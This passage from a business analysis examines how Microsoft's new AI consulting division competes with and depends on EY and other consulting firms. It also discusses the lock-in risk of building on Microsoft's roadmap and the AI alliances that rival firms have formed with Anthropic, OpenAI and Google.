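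Microsoft can also afford to charge less. Lane Shelton, who heads advisory services at Directions on Microsoft, compares the new division to Microsoft's earlier campaign to move customers to Azure. In his view, free help is the cost of winning a customer, and Microsoft recovers it by charging for metered use of AI services. Microsoft published no prices at the launch, so it may charge for some or all of the work. But if EY quoted the manufacturer $1 million for the invoice project and Microsoft offered to do it for free, EY couldn't match that price, because it doesn't sell the software that would repay the work.

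Even if Microsoft never bids against EY, it gains when consulting becomes cheaper. If the manufacturer has $1.5 million for the project and pays the consultants $1 million, it has $500,000 left for software. If it pays them $500,000, it has $1 million left, so Microsoft can sell it twice as much. EY and Microsoft both want the project to go ahead, but each wants a larger share of the client's budget.

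The counterargument is that Microsoft has too many customers to serve alone. If all 6,000 people were engineers working in teams of five, and each project took six months, they could finish 2,400 projects a year. Microsoft has 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats. At 10,000 seats each, that would be 47,000 customers, and one project for each would take nearly 20 years. Most customers are smaller, so the actual number of customers is far higher. AI tools could shorten projects, but even at four times the speed, Microsoft would need years to reach them all.

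Althoff seems to accept this. In May, before he launched the division, he told Millward's publication that partners were "really the only way" Microsoft would succeed with AI. In July he still said that Microsoft would rely on partners to reach customers worldwide, and named EY, Accenture, Capgemini, KPMG and PwC. Deloitte is probably not on the list because it audits Microsoft.

The other suppliers are hiring engineers while also seeking partnerships with consultants. OpenAI is putting $150 million into a partner network that includes Accenture, Bain and Boston Consulting Group, according to 赵. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said demand for Claude was growing faster than any single way of delivering it could handle. These companies would have little reason to pay for such networks if they expected to replace consultants soon.

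EY also does work that Microsoft shows no sign of wanting, such as preparing tax returns. Auditor independence rules stop EY from building finance agents for the companies it audits, so Microsoft doesn't compete with EY for that work.

The evidence suggests that Microsoft competes with EY for some of the most attractive projects and needs consulting firms for most of the rest. The Frontier Company's named clients are large and well known, and Althoff mentioned no consulting firm when he described the work for them. But adding AI to the stock exchange's data product is software development, and EY probably would not have done most of it. Foley expects the division to hurt Microsoft's partners other than the five large ones, because Microsoft could go directly to those partners' customers.

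The other four firms on Althoff's list are a bigger threat to EY, because Microsoft needs large consulting firms but not EY in particular. Althoff also didn't explain whether the engineers promised to EY in May now belong to the new division. If they do, EY's clients will have to compete for the engineers' time with clients of Microsoft, Accenture, Capgemini, KPMG and PwC.

### The warning about Microsoft's roadmap

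Shelton warns clients that an engineer from the Frontier Company brings not only technical help but also Microsoft's plan for which products it will develop, change or retire: "That's Microsoft's roadmap being installed as your architecture." He advises them to understand this before they next renew their contracts.

For example, a Microsoft engineer might design the manufacturer's invoice agent around a Copilot Studio feature that Microsoft plans to release next spring. If Microsoft releases it on time, the manufacturer gets a better agent than an outsider could have built, but if Microsoft drops it, the agent has to be redesigned by the manufacturer.

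The effect on price may be larger. Suppose it would cost the manufacturer $300,000 to rebuild its agents on another company's platform. When a three-year contract comes up for renewal, Microsoft can charge up to $100,000 a year more than an equally good competitor before switching would save the manufacturer money. This margin grows with each agent the manufacturer builds before then.

Althoff responds to worries about dependence by saying that clients can choose among models. Microsoft Foundry offers more than 11,000, according to *Microsoft launches AI-focused professional services business with $2.5B investment* (Deutscher, 2026). This is an advantage over a venture that exists to install Claude or OpenAI's models, since the best model for reading invoices may change several times during a three-year contract. But it doesn't answer Shelton, because a client that replaces an OpenAI model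 with Claude inside Foundry still has its workflows, permissions and data connections on Microsoft's platform.

The same risk applies to the EY initiative, whose teams also build with Microsoft's products. EY's consultants could warn a client about a risky design, although EY has also invested in the partnership. To protect itself, the client should get a list of the parts that depend on unreleased features and an estimate of the cost of leaving before the work starts, while it can still go elsewhere cheaply.

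### What the other large firms chose

EY's main competitors mostly use several AI suppliers. Anthropic has signed up all three other Big Four firms. Deloitte was the first, in October 2025, with a plan to give Claude to more than 470,000 employees, according to LeadDev's *Deloitte rolls out Claude to 470,000 employees* (2025).

PwC and KPMG followed in the week before the EY–Microsoft announcement. PwC said on 14 May that it would train 30,000 American staff on Claude and set up a Claude-based group to work for clients' finance chiefs (SiliconANGLE, *PwC expands Anthropic alliance, will train 30,000 staff on Claude*, 2026). That group will compete directly with EY's finance projects.

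KPMG's deal shows that a firm can use Microsoft and Anthropic together. KPMG is giving Claude to more than 276,000 employees and adding it to Digital Gateway, its platform for tax and other client work, which runs on Microsoft Azure. In Anthropic's *KPMG integrates Claude across its core business and workforce* (2026), Rema Serafi, KPMG's US head of tax, says that building an agent to help clients with changing tax rules used to take weeks and now takes minutes. Like many of EY's figures, this claim comes from an announcement by two partners, and no published test supports it. It also covers only the time to build the agent. Someone still has to check that the agent has the tax rules right, which may take longer.

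The same three firms also work with Google. On 22 April 2026, all three announced new work with Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for company AI agents. PwC (2026) opened a centre to help clients adopt it, and KPMG (2026) used it to offer agents to clients in regulated industries. Deloitte created a separate practice for it, according to Google Cloud's *Deloitte Accelerates AI Transformation on Gemini Enterprise* (2026). EY audits Google's parent company, so it couldn't sell jointly with Google in the same way.

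Accenture, which has no audit business, has gone furthest. It is giving Copilot to its entire staff, has formed a business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 people for it, according to CIO&Leader's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Multi-Year Partnership to Drive Enterprise AI Innovation*. *OpenAI Partners With McKinsey, BCG, and Accenture to Accelerate Enterprise AI* (Curry, 2026) reports that Accenture also joined OpenAI's "Frontier Alliances" in February, along with Boston Consulting Group, Capgemini and McKinsey.

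A firm with several such alliances can offer a client more choice, and it loses less if one supplier falls behind. But training 30,000 people on each supplier's products is expensive, and an alliance that consists mainly of announcements doesn't help a client whose agent has stopped working. By concentrating on Microsoft, EY may get more experienced teams and quicker help from Microsoft's engineers, though neither company has published evidence of this.

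However, EY also works with other technology companies. In March 2026 it launched a sales product built with the data company Snowflake and the design company Canva, and the chipmaker NVIDIA named it a partner of the year, as EY noted beneath its May release. Snowflake competes with Microsoft Fabric, so EY is willing to use a rival's product even where Microsoft sells one. In July, EY's American firm extended its alliance with SymphonyAI, which supplies industry-specific AI software, beyond retail and financial services to manufacturing. According to EY (2026), SymphonyAI's software is now part of EY's product for order-to-cash, the process from a customer's order to payment.

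These alliances mostly add specialised tools. EY's consultants can use Claude and OpenAI's models through Foundry, so a client that wants a particular model may not have to leave the EY–Microsoft initiative. A client that wants to leave Microsoft's platform has more reason to ask for a bid from Accenture, or from a Big Four firm that can sell jointly with Google.
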